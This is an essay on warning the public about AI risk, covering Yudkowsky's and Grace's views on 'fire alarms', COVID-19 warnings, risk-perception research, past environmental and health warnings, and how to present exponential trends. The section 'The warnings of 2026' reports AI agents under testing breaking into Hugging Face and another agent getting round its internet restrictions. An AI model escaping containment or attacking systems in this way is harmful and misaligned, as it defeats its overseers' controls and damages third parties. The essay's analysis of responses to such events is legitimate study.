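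Correcting such mistakes might have a large effect or none. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot unprompted, one will join when one other person is rioting, one will join when two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the next follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first person riots alone. An observer would call the first crowd furious and the second peaceful, although only one person's threshold differs between them.

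If concern about AI works like this, we can't tell much about how worried people in an office are from how calm they seem. One more person speaking up could lead many others to do the same, or none.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no alarm will come

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI. He argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave mainly by creating common knowledge, rather than by telling them there is a fire. Everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false, yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when an alarm rings.

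Yudkowsky argues that no generally accepted warning will come before AGI, because people will always be able to explain a sign away. People once treated chess as such a sign, but when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer could play chess well by narrow methods. AlphaGo later mastered the board game Go with more general methods. Yudkowsky took that more seriously, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

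Yudkowsky doesn't think experts will see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people also say "fifty years" when something really is fifty years away. He argues that an expert who can't yet see how to do something will feel the same whether it is a few years away or fifty.

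He also describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was far off, except for two who stayed quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that AI wouldn't score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50 and 60%. Within months a paper reported results of up to 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but made it look less safe.

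If no alarm is coming, people who wait for one will wait until it is too late. Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feel too unsure to act. They can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what people should do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, they were hesitating because of other people, not because the date is uncertain.

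Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a shock would fix a society that is handling a problem badly. He calls this the law of continued failure. In his example, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number won't become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that people hold back when others are present, but she thinks Yudkowsky has misunderstood both fire alarms and how groups respond to danger. People often ignore alarms. In a televised rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. This is only an anecdote, because the researchers never wrote it up. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

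When alarms do get people out of a building, she thinks they work for ordinary reasons. An alarm wakes people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. In a dormitory or a school, an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave, and anyone who stays has to argue with that authority. An alarm also gives a cautious person a reason to leave that they can cite besides their own fear. People worried about AI can already cite evidence like this, such as the median researcher's estimate of the risk.

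In her account, concern in a group usually builds step by step. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and somebody gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. Her examples of public caution that grew without any single alarm include restrictions on ozone-damaging chemicals and the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. A few worried scientists started both, and others joined them as the evidence improved.

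She also questions whether the experiment shows a bias. The smoke was harmless, so the people who sat still were right in a sense. Groups have more information than individuals, and people on their own may be the ones who overreact. She doubts, too, that people are hiding fear. She says she would find it just as hard to leave a silent room to collect hundred-dollar bills falling past the window, or to tell a large group heading to a Japanese restaurant that an Italian one would suit everyone better. If she is right, people avoid standing out in general, and concern about AI gets easier to express once some respectable people have expressed it.

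Events since 2017 fit parts of both accounts. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed several tests once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including Go and creating art, and that few people treated them as such. Yudkowsky predicted this, but he also expected opinion to stay roughly where it was until very near the end, and it has moved a long way. In the survey he cited in 2017, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the equivalent date was 2042, 18 years away. No single event persuaded every researcher, though the release of ChatGPT drew a lot of attention to AI and its risks. Yudkowsky could answer that he allowed for shorter forecasts, and that people still disagree about whether it is time to act.

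Grace's account better describes how groups change their minds. But she admits that the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge, and that she expects coordinated action on AI to come too late.

### Who warned about COVID-19, and when?

Early 2020 is a useful test because the danger grew quickly and people left dated records of what they thought. In a Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January, 37% of Americans were very concerned about the new coronavirus spreading in the United States. Some North American shops had already sold out of masks. On 2 February *The New York Times* reported that many leading experts thought a pandemic was likely. On 25 February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told people to prepare for disruption that might be severe, and San Francisco declared an emergency.

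The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Posts on the site stayed cautious about the pandemic until the last days of February, and the most prominent one telling readers to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC's warning. Some members have congratulated the community on seeing the pandemic coming early, but the posts don't support this, though some members may have prepared without posting about it. Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the British prime minister, has also credited the community with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. But by mid-March more than 200 scientists were publicly asking the government for tougher measures.

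The people who had read the most about the danger of waiting for an alarm acted at about the same time as everyone else. Perhaps knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. Or they may have weighed the same evidence as the health agencies and reached the same view at the same time, which would not be a failure.

Most of January and February looks like the gradual escalation that Grace describes, but the change in the second week of March was abrupt. On 11 March the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. On 13 March the United States declared a national emergency and 15 states closed their schools. These announcements added little to what experts knew about the virus, but they showed everyone that everyone else was now taking it seriously, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by an alarm. The alarm came late. If infections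 were doubling every four days, they grew about 19-fold in the 17 days between the CDC's warning and the national emergency.

COVID-19 was also an easier case than AI because people could watch hospitals fill in China and Italy before their own did. If another country lost control of a superintelligent system, nobody could watch it happen before it affected them.

### The warnings of 2026

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which would show that AI has become very capable, from a warning shot, in which AI causes harm or misbehaves. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a warning shot. OpenAI's agents broke in while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

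Companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It paused much more in September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

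The events didn't produce common knowledge that it was time to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yudkowsky would have expected this disagreement, but he would have had more trouble predicting that two of the leading companies would publicly favour a slower pace while it continued.

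Of the events that followed the attack, OpenAI's pauses are the most likely to have resulted from it, because the company linked them to its own agents' behaviour. The attack's link to Amodei's essay is weaker, since AI had also become much more capable that year, and he might have written it anyway. The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies became public in September, but Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The survey that AI Impacts published in September can't reflect the attack, because researchers had answered it long before.

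To find out whether the public changed its mind, pollsters would have to repeat a question from before July word for word. Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little to regulate AI would work. With samples the size of Annenberg's, a change of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even a 10-point rise wouldn't show whether the attack, the pauses, Amodei's essay or something unrelated had caused it.

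Any rise in concern might not last. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem while the public hardly notices it, until a dramatic event causes alarm and enthusiasm for a quick solution. People then gradually realise how much a solution would cost, some get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that don't hurt most people day to day and aren't exciting enough to hold their attention. AI fits this description only partly, because new systems and new accidents keep putting it back in the news. Downs also thought that institutions set up during the alarm often outlast it. If he is right, how worried people were in September 2026 matters less than whether the outside evaluators are still working after the public loses interest.

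### Setting an alarm in advance

Grace points out that people built fire alarms and decided beforehand what everyone should do when they ring. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable signs in advance and getting respected institutions to agree on how to respond to each one. A company could also appoint someone like a fire warden, with the authority to stop a project. People who write such rules long before an emergency don't have to look frightened in front of others. But Yudkowsky's objection still partly holds, because when a sign appears, a company that wants to continue can argue that the test was badly designed.

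Some of her other remedies don't need an institution. She thinks people talk more honestly about a worry with one other person than in front of a room, and that the first person to act often makes the largest difference. These are plausible guesses that she hasn't tested. The researcher who puts the risk at 10% could easily try them by asking one colleague over lunch what number he would give. If he says 10% too, they will both have learned that people in their office were partly pretending to be calm.

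## What has been learned from sixty years of telling people about risks?

People who warn the public about AI face problems that others met when warning about nuclear power, chemicals and disease. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1995) divides what those communicators learned into stages, each based on a belief that begins "All we have to do is". At first, they thought all they had to do was get the numbers right. Later they tried telling people the numbers, explaining them, pointing out that people had accepted similar risks before, showing that the risk was a good deal, treating people nicely, and making them partners. Fischhoff admits that this history is speculative, because nobody had documented it systematically. He also thinks communicators still need the skills they learned at every stage.

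### Getting the numbers right and handing them over

At first, engineers saw no need to discuss risks they were keeping small. Often they were right, since many hazards never attract attention. But when a hazard does, earlier silence looks like concealment. Engineers then shared their calculations largely unchanged, and few people could follow them. Suspicious readers adjusted the figures up or down, and others focused on the few points they could judge for themselves, such as whether an evacuation plan would work.

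Even a correct figure depends on a choice about what to count. Suppose air pollution in a town kills 100 old people a year who would each have lived another 10 years, and road crashes kill 50 young people who would each have lived another 60. Pollution causes twice as many deaths, but crashes take away three times as many years of life (3,000 against 1,000).

Psychologists also found that the public and the experts meant different things by "risk". In the psychometric approach, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, then look for ratings that correlate. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reported that two dimensions accounted for much of the pattern. The first is dread, which people feel about hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new,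 invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose rankings mostly followed yearly deaths, ranked it twentieth.

More accurate death counts wouldn't necessarily have ended this disagreement. Fischhoff points out that experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about its risk, perhaps because laypeople gave more weight to a possible catastrophe. Scientists can study how large such a catastrophe might be, but how much weight it deserves is a question of public policy.

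A superintelligent system that escaped human control would presumably score high on dread and unfamiliarity, while a chatbot that helps with homework would score low on both. Slovic's work therefore helps explain why many people say they are worried when a pollster mentions loss of control, but not why they rank AI below other problems.

### Explaining how a danger works

When giving people only the numbers failed, communicators tried to explain them, and often explained far too much. Fischhoff describes work in which Jon Merz calculated how learning about each possible side effect of a neck-artery operation would change a rational patient's decision. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. A doctor should make sure that patients understand those few, without hiding the others.

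People who want to know how a danger works need more than a few estimates. *Risk Communication* (2002), by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, sets out a method for helping them, called the mental-models approach. The chapter *Our Mental Models Approach* opens with the method's guiding rule, which is to concentrate on what people need to know but don't already know.

1. Experts draw an influence diagram, which shows what affects what. Arrows might run from cracks in the foundations and poor ventilation to the concentration of radon, and from there to lung cancer.
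2. Researchers interview people with open-ended questions such as "What can you tell me about radon?", so that people can bring up beliefs that no expert would have thought to ask about.
3. They give a larger group a structured questionnaire to find out how common those beliefs are.
4. They write a message that fills the important gaps and corrects the important mistakes.
5. They test it on readers and revise it.

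Interviews about radon revealed that some people thought it contaminates a house permanently, a belief experts might easily have missed. These people have little reason to test, and hearing again that radon causes cancer could make them even less willing. They need to know that radon decays within days and that better ventilation can remove it.

The method takes time. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* replaced the method's interviews with questionnaires because the staff were too busy, and questionnaires make unexpected beliefs harder to explore.

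AI presents a more basic difficulty. Experts would have to agree on the influence diagram, but they disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards would work. They could draw several diagrams and mark the disputed arrows. Interviews would still help communicators find out what people picture when they hear that AI might escape control. Field suggests teaching AI experts concepts such as instrumental convergence, but communicators should first check whether learning these concepts would change any of the experts' decisions.

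### Risks people have already accepted

Communicators also tried telling people that a new risk was no greater than one they already took, such as driving. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr looked for a general rule about which risks society accepts. He assumed that accident records reveal lasting public preferences, and compared the risk of death from different activities with their monetary benefits. The records suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them, and that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit. An activity twice as beneficial could therefore be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

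Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his formulas depended too much on his assumptions. His cube rule came partly from miners' wages. When they subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay for the work, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. For imposed risks, they dropped one arbitrarily placed point, and the remaining three suggested a power of about six. The two fitted lines crossed, so the data gave no fixed ratio between voluntary and imposed risk.

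Starr had presented his results cautiously, and Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and control matter. But past behaviour shows at most which risks people accepted given what they knew. An American who took up smoking in 1930, for example, did not knowingly accept a risk of lung cancer.

Comparisons with familiar risks annoy people partly because people can reasonably accept a large risk that brings a large benefit and refuse a small one that brings none. Fischhoff notes that even a well-known guide to making such comparisons warned its readers, in capital letters, that using its figures could severely damage their credibility. The comparison between AI and bridges helps people grasp how large a 10% chance of disaster is, but it doesn't settle whether any benefit of AI could justify that risk.

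Communicators therefore began to describe benefits too, and found that wording affects how people judge a trade-off. People find a payment less attractive than a losing gamble when it is called a "sure loss", but more attractive when it is called an "insurance premium". A rise in risk from one in a million to two in a million can be described as a doubling or as an increase of one in a million. Someone who gives only one description may look manipulative, even if they chose it because it seemed natural.

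### Outrage, trust and partnership

People also care about how those responsible for a risk treat them. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, the consultant Peter Sandman (1994) puts the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means that harm accounts for only 4% of the variation in concern. He calls the expected harm "hazard" and everything else that upsets people, including unfairness, dishonesty and lack of choice, "outrage". His formula can't be calculated, since deaths and unfairness have no common unit, but it helps to explain why a company that hides a small leak can get into more trouble than one that admits a larger one.

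Sandman (1991) writes in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* that communicators try to increase outrage when the hazard is high and reduce it when the hazard is low. Campaigners against smoking increased outrage by drawing attention to second-hand smoke, because a waiter in a smoky restaurant has much less choice about the risk than a smoker does. The technique works equally well for a communicator who has misjudged the hazard, so it doesn't replace finding out how large the hazard is.

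People who issue a warning cannot control how others pass it on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares society to a stereo that can turn signals about a danger up or down. Scientists, journalists, activists, officials and friends all select and reinterpret what they hear. Their reactions then have further effects, such as new regulations or falling house prices. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably kill nobody through radiation, but it led to stricter rules and stronger opposition to nuclear power worldwide. Radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, by contrast, drew little concern relative to the harm they did.

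Kasperson and colleagues call their work a framework rather than a finished theory, and it can't yet predict which dangers society will exaggerate. They also say that there is no "true" risk apart from society's response, which makes it hard to say which risks society has exaggerated or played down. In practice, expert estimates can serve as the baseline, although for AI these vary enormously. The framework is still a reason to check what an audience has already heard, and from whom, before writing another warning.

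By the late 1980s, researchers had largely stopped assuming that the public only needed to listen. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) defined risk communication as an exchange of information and opinion among individuals, groups and institutions. It counted communication as successful if people understood the issue better and felt adequately informed, even if they still disagreed with the communicator. By this standard, success can't be measured by how many people are persuaded, and someone who learns more about AI risk but decides to do nothing about it may still have been well served.

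Fischhoff's last stage, partnership, goes further than politeness. Experts ask people what they know and what concerns them early enough for the answers to affect the analysis. For example, a factory might invite its neighbours to join a standing committee. Taking part can alert the neighbours to problems they had never imagined, and it doesn't remove real conflicts of interest. *Science, Values, & Risk* reports that risk communication, despite some local successes, had not stemmed the major conflicts over technology. Fischhoff hopes for "fewer, but better conflicts".

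Later research has not found a quick way to get results either. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, which reviews work published since 2010, concludes that changing a single attribute of a message is unlikely to be enough.

### Three warnings that proved right

Even a warning that everyone understands may not reduce the danger. Scientists were right to warn about smoking, ozone depletion and climate change, which all harmed people slowly, but the responses differed greatly.

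| Risk | Major warnings | Major laws and treaties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking in the United States | 1964 Surgeon General's report | Warning labels from 1966, no broadcast advertising from 1971 | 42% of adults smoked in 1965, about 11% in the early 2020s |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 hypothesis, 1985 Antarctic finding | 1987 Montreal Protocol | Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals |
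| Climate change | 1979 National Academy of Sciences report, 1988 testimony to Congress | 1992 UN climate convention, 1997 Kyoto Protocol, 2015 Paris Agreement | Yearly fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 37 billion in 2023 |

Americans learned that smoking was dangerous much faster than they quit. In Gallup polls, the share who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The share of adults who smoked fell only from 42% in 1965 to 37% in 1970, and took about forty years to halve. Nicotine is addictive, and tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence.

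Repeated warnings seem to have reduced smoking more than a single famous report did. From 1967 to 1970, American broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials also had to give time to messages against smoking, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7%. When the commercials went off the air in 1971, most of those messages did too, and by 1973 consumption had regained about half of that drop. Other things changed in those years, so this is only suggestive. Later, taxes and smoke-free laws reduced smoking even among people who had known the danger for years. A 10% rise in price typically cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%.

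People began to act on ozone loss before anyone had observed it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Many Americans gave up spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Giving up sprays was easy, because a roll-on deodorant works about as well. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

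In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third. Twenty-eight months later, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said that the ozone hole played little part in the talks because scientists had not yet established its cause. The vivid image of a "hole" in the sky, which often gets the credit for the agreement, may still have increased public support for a treaty.

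Industry's position probably mattered at least as much. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. The largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and governments tightened it to a full phase-out as the evidence improved.

The public has had plenty of information and images about climate change. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, and later research barely changed that range for decades. In the hot, dry summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the warming had begun. Emissions have risen by more than half since then. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, good substitutes were expensive, and companies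 with a lot to lose paid for campaigns against the science and the treaties.

Some countries did cut emissions quickly once substitutes were available and prices favoured them. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012. It began charging power stations extra for their carbon emissions in 2013, and closed its last coal plant in 2024. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% during the 2010s, partly because governments had subsidised it when it was expensive. Warnings may have helped persuade governments to pay those subsidies, so information may matter even where it changes few people's habits directly.

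### A warning that looked excessive afterwards

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that experts associated with the pandemic of 1918. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal disorder. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 recipients.

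Preparing may still have been the right decision. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. If the chance of a repeat was 2%, the expected loss was 13,500 lives. Vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,150 extra cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, most of them not fatal. A vaccine that prevented even half of the expected deaths would have been well worth that harm, although officials didn't know about the side effect when they decided.

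Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign in 1978, made the better criticism that officials had decided at the same time to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. The officials could have made and stored the vaccine, agreed on what would lead them to start or stop vaccinating, and watched for outbreaks elsewhere. Waiting would have been risky, because influenza can spread faster than a government can vaccinate people, but they would at least have weighed that risk against the value of learning more.

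### What AI has in common with these cases

We can't use three successful warnings and one false alarm to estimate how often warnings are right, or how much of each result was due to information. People choose such cases because they are famous. Several causes changed at once, and we can't know what would have happened in the 1970s without Molina and Rowland. A warning that people heed in time may also look unnecessary afterwards. The cases do show that information sometimes changes what people do even before the damage is visible, as it did with spray cans, but that total emissions can keep rising despite decades of it.

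AI companies, like tobacco companies, profit from a popular product and have a reason to play down its dangers. But much of the harm from smoking falls on smokers, and doctors could count the deaths, whereas nobody can count deaths from a superintelligent system in advance. A forty-year response, like the one to smoking, would also be far too slow if the common forecasts of AI progress are roughly right.

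The ozone case is more encouraging, because scientists used theory to warn about CFCs before most of the harm occurred, and only a few companies made most of these chemicals. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, too. But a refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, while a less capable AI system may not do what its buyers want. Safer, more specialised systems might replace general ones for some uses. A government that thinks general AI will bring it military power also has a much stronger reason to break an agreement than one that wants to keep making CFCs.

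That temptation makes AI more like climate change, where each country gains by continuing while others cut back. But AI has one advantage, since inspectors could visit a few dozen large data centers more easily than all the world's cars, boilers and power stations.

Like the officials of 1976, people deciding what to do about AI must act on a probability they can't calculate from past cases. Grace's proposal to agree on warning signs and responses in advance would let them prepare a measure without deciding at the same time to use it.

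## How should a compounding trend be shown so that people extrapolate it correctly?

An official who has agreed on a warning sign in advance still needs to know roughly how soon it might appear, and people judge this badly when a quantity grows exponentially. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so that the quantity doubles at fixed intervals. Several measures of AI progress, including the one in METR's well-known graph, have grown roughly like this. If N(0) is the amount now and d is the doubling time, the amount after time t is

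N(t) = N(0) · 2^(t/d).

If duckweed covers 10 square metres of a lake and doubles every week, it will cover 20 square metres after one week, 160 after four and 10,240 after ten. Most people who estimate the tenth week's figure without a calculator guess far too low. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and a 1975 paper by Wagenaar and Sagaria is the classic study of it.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described people's guesses with a formula that Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compare with later ones. In the notation used here, a person guesses

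α · N(0) · 2^(βt/d).

If α and β are both 1, the guess is correct. A β below 1 has the same effect as counting only part of the time that passes, and an α above 1 raises all of a person's guesses by the same proportion. (This β is unrelated to the one that measures present bias.) Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.5 expects duckweed to grow as much in ten weeks as it really grows in five, and guesses 320 square metres instead of 10,240. Levy and Tasoff proposed a different formula, in which the guess is a mixture of the true curve and a straight line.

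Many people underestimated exponential growth early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, showed 334 people in 43 countries three weeks of real case numbers from unnamed countries, and paid them extra for accurate predictions of the next two weeks. For the later part of the outbreaks, the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000 cases, while the real averages were 17,450 and 55,934. The predictions curved upwards, but much less than the real numbers did.

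People who underestimated the growth more also reported slightly weaker compliance with precautions such as hand-washing. Bias in the predictions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in reported compliance. This is also only a correlation, and careful people may be better at both predicting growth and following precautions.

### Doubling times and dates

The wording of a trend can greatly affect how well people extrapolate it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele asked 459 students at Swiss universities, in subjects such as law and medicine, to solve a simple problem about an epidemic without calculators. A country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day, which is the same as doubling every three days. After 30 days it will have about a million cases.

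Each student saw one of four versions. They learned either the daily growth rate or the doubling time, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million cases.

| What students learned | What they estimated | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
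| Cases double every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| Cases grow by 26% a day | Time until 1 million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Cases double every 3 days | Time until 1 million cases | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with an α of 1, the median of 15,000 corresponds to a β of about 0.4 and the median of 256,000 to about 0.8. Students who estimated the time did much better. Even the 42% in the third row isn't a sign of bias, because random errors around the right answer would put about half of the guesses on each side of it.

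People might pick 30 days without thinking, because it is a month. But the students did nearly as well with a slower epidemic that grew by 9% a day. The correct answer was about 80 days, and the median answers were 90 days for those who knew the growth rate and 80 for those who knew the doubling time.

Time is easier to estimate than case numbers, likely in part because miscounting the doublings causes a smaller error. If cases double every three days, going from 974 to a million takes about ten doublings, or 30 days. Someone who thinks only eight doublings fit into 30 days will predict about 249,000 cases, a quarter of the true number. Someone who thinks reaching a million takes twelve doublings will predict 36 days instead of 30.

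The students also estimated the effect of precautions that slowed the growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days. These would prevent about 985,000 of the million cases in the first 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who knew the growth rates and 82,000 among those who knew the doubling times. When asked instead how much time the precautions would gain before the millionth case, the two groups gave median answers of 60 and 50 days, and the correct answer was 50. So if a policy would slow some dangerous trend in AI, people will probably understand its value better if they hear "this would give us another year" than if they hear a percentage cut in the growth rate.

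Knowing about the bias didn't protect the students from it. Of those who estimated the number of cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that most other participants had probably answered too low, but most of them had answered too low themselves.

### Working forward one step at a time

A warning about the bias seemed to work better in three American experiments from the same month, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). Lammers, Crusius and Gast first asked participants to recall the case count for each of the past five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 46%. They remembered too many cases at the start and too few at the end, so someone can be alarmed about a problem early on and still underestimate how large it will become.

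In the second experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly think cases increase at a steady pace, and that the number of patients was in fact doubling every three days. They estimated the growth better than the others and supported social distancing more. But the control group wasn't told the doubling time, so this information may have helped more than the warning did. That would fit the Swiss result, in which doubling times helped and awareness of the bias didn't.

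The third experiment was a cleaner test. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases in 15 days. Half gave only a final figure, and the other half also wrote down estimates for every third day. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high on average, and its members supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly. But participants expressed this support minutes after the exercise, and the experiment did not measure whether they stayed at home.

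Working in steps helps because people can do each step in their heads. Few people can calculate 2⁵ × 40,000 at a glance, but most can double 40,000 to 80,000 and then to 160,000.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

On an ordinary, linear axis, the marks for 200, 400 and 600 are evenly spaced because each step adds the same amount. On a logarithmic axis, the marks for 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced because each step multiplies by the same amount. Exponential growth therefore looks like an ever steeper curve on a linear axis and a straight line on a logarithmic one.

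Linear and logarithmic axes both mislead people, but in different tasks. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 students in Vilnius a graph of invented COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Half the students studied foreign languages and half computer science.

People read the linear graph more accurately. When the researchers asked how many new cases Spain had on the sixth day, 86% answered correctly with the linear graph and 42% with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay halfway between 100 and 1,000, which means about 300, but many students read it as 500.

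Students made better predictions with the logarithmic graph. The Czech outbreak was following the same path as the larger Spanish one, a few days behind, but on the linear graph it still looked more like Finland's small outbreak. Asked which country's outbreak the Czech one would come to resemble, 96% of students with the logarithmic axis correctly chose Spain, compared with 60% of those with the linear axis. Students also predicted the number of Czech cases on the tenth day, which was 640. Both groups guessed too low with the linear axis (an average of 282 for language students and 414 for computer science students) and too high with the logarithmic axis.

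The researchers then gave a two-slide lesson that explained the axis and added more labels, and asked the same questions again. On the question about Spain's sixth day, computer science students with the logarithmic axis went from 35% to 89% correct, while language students improved only from 50% to 58%. On the question about which country the Czech Republic would resemble, students with the linear axis went from 61% to 93%. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra labels or from a second try, because no group repeated the questions without the lesson.

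*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also supports using a logarithmic axis for predictions, at least at growth rates of around 31%. Changing the range of the vertical axis didn't affect people's predictions in that study either.

Another large experiment found the opposite. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. People also predicted total deaths a week later. About 41% of the linear group gave a number within the likely range from a standard statistical forecast, compared with about 30% of the logarithmic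 group, whose predictions were higher.

A plausible explanation is that American deaths were no longer growing exponentially. They rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the following week, a doubling time of about 15 days, whereas the number of patients in March had doubled every three days. On the linear graph, people could get close to the right answer by extending the end of the curve in a straight line. On the logarithmic graph, they had to extend a bending line and then read a number off an axis where the point halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 looks like 55,000 but means about 32,000. Romano and colleagues didn't compare different growth rates, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a logarithmic axis helps people predict while the growth rate is steady, but can mislead them once it falls.

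The choice of axis clearly affects what people understand, but there is little evidence that it affects what they want governments to do. Romano and colleagues conclude that it does, reporting, for example, that the linear group wanted businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer. But that difference appears only after they adjust for other answers, including how well people understood the graph, which depended on the axis. Without the adjustment, the two randomly assigned groups differed by about two days, which could easily be chance. A Canadian experiment, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, found no effect on policy support.

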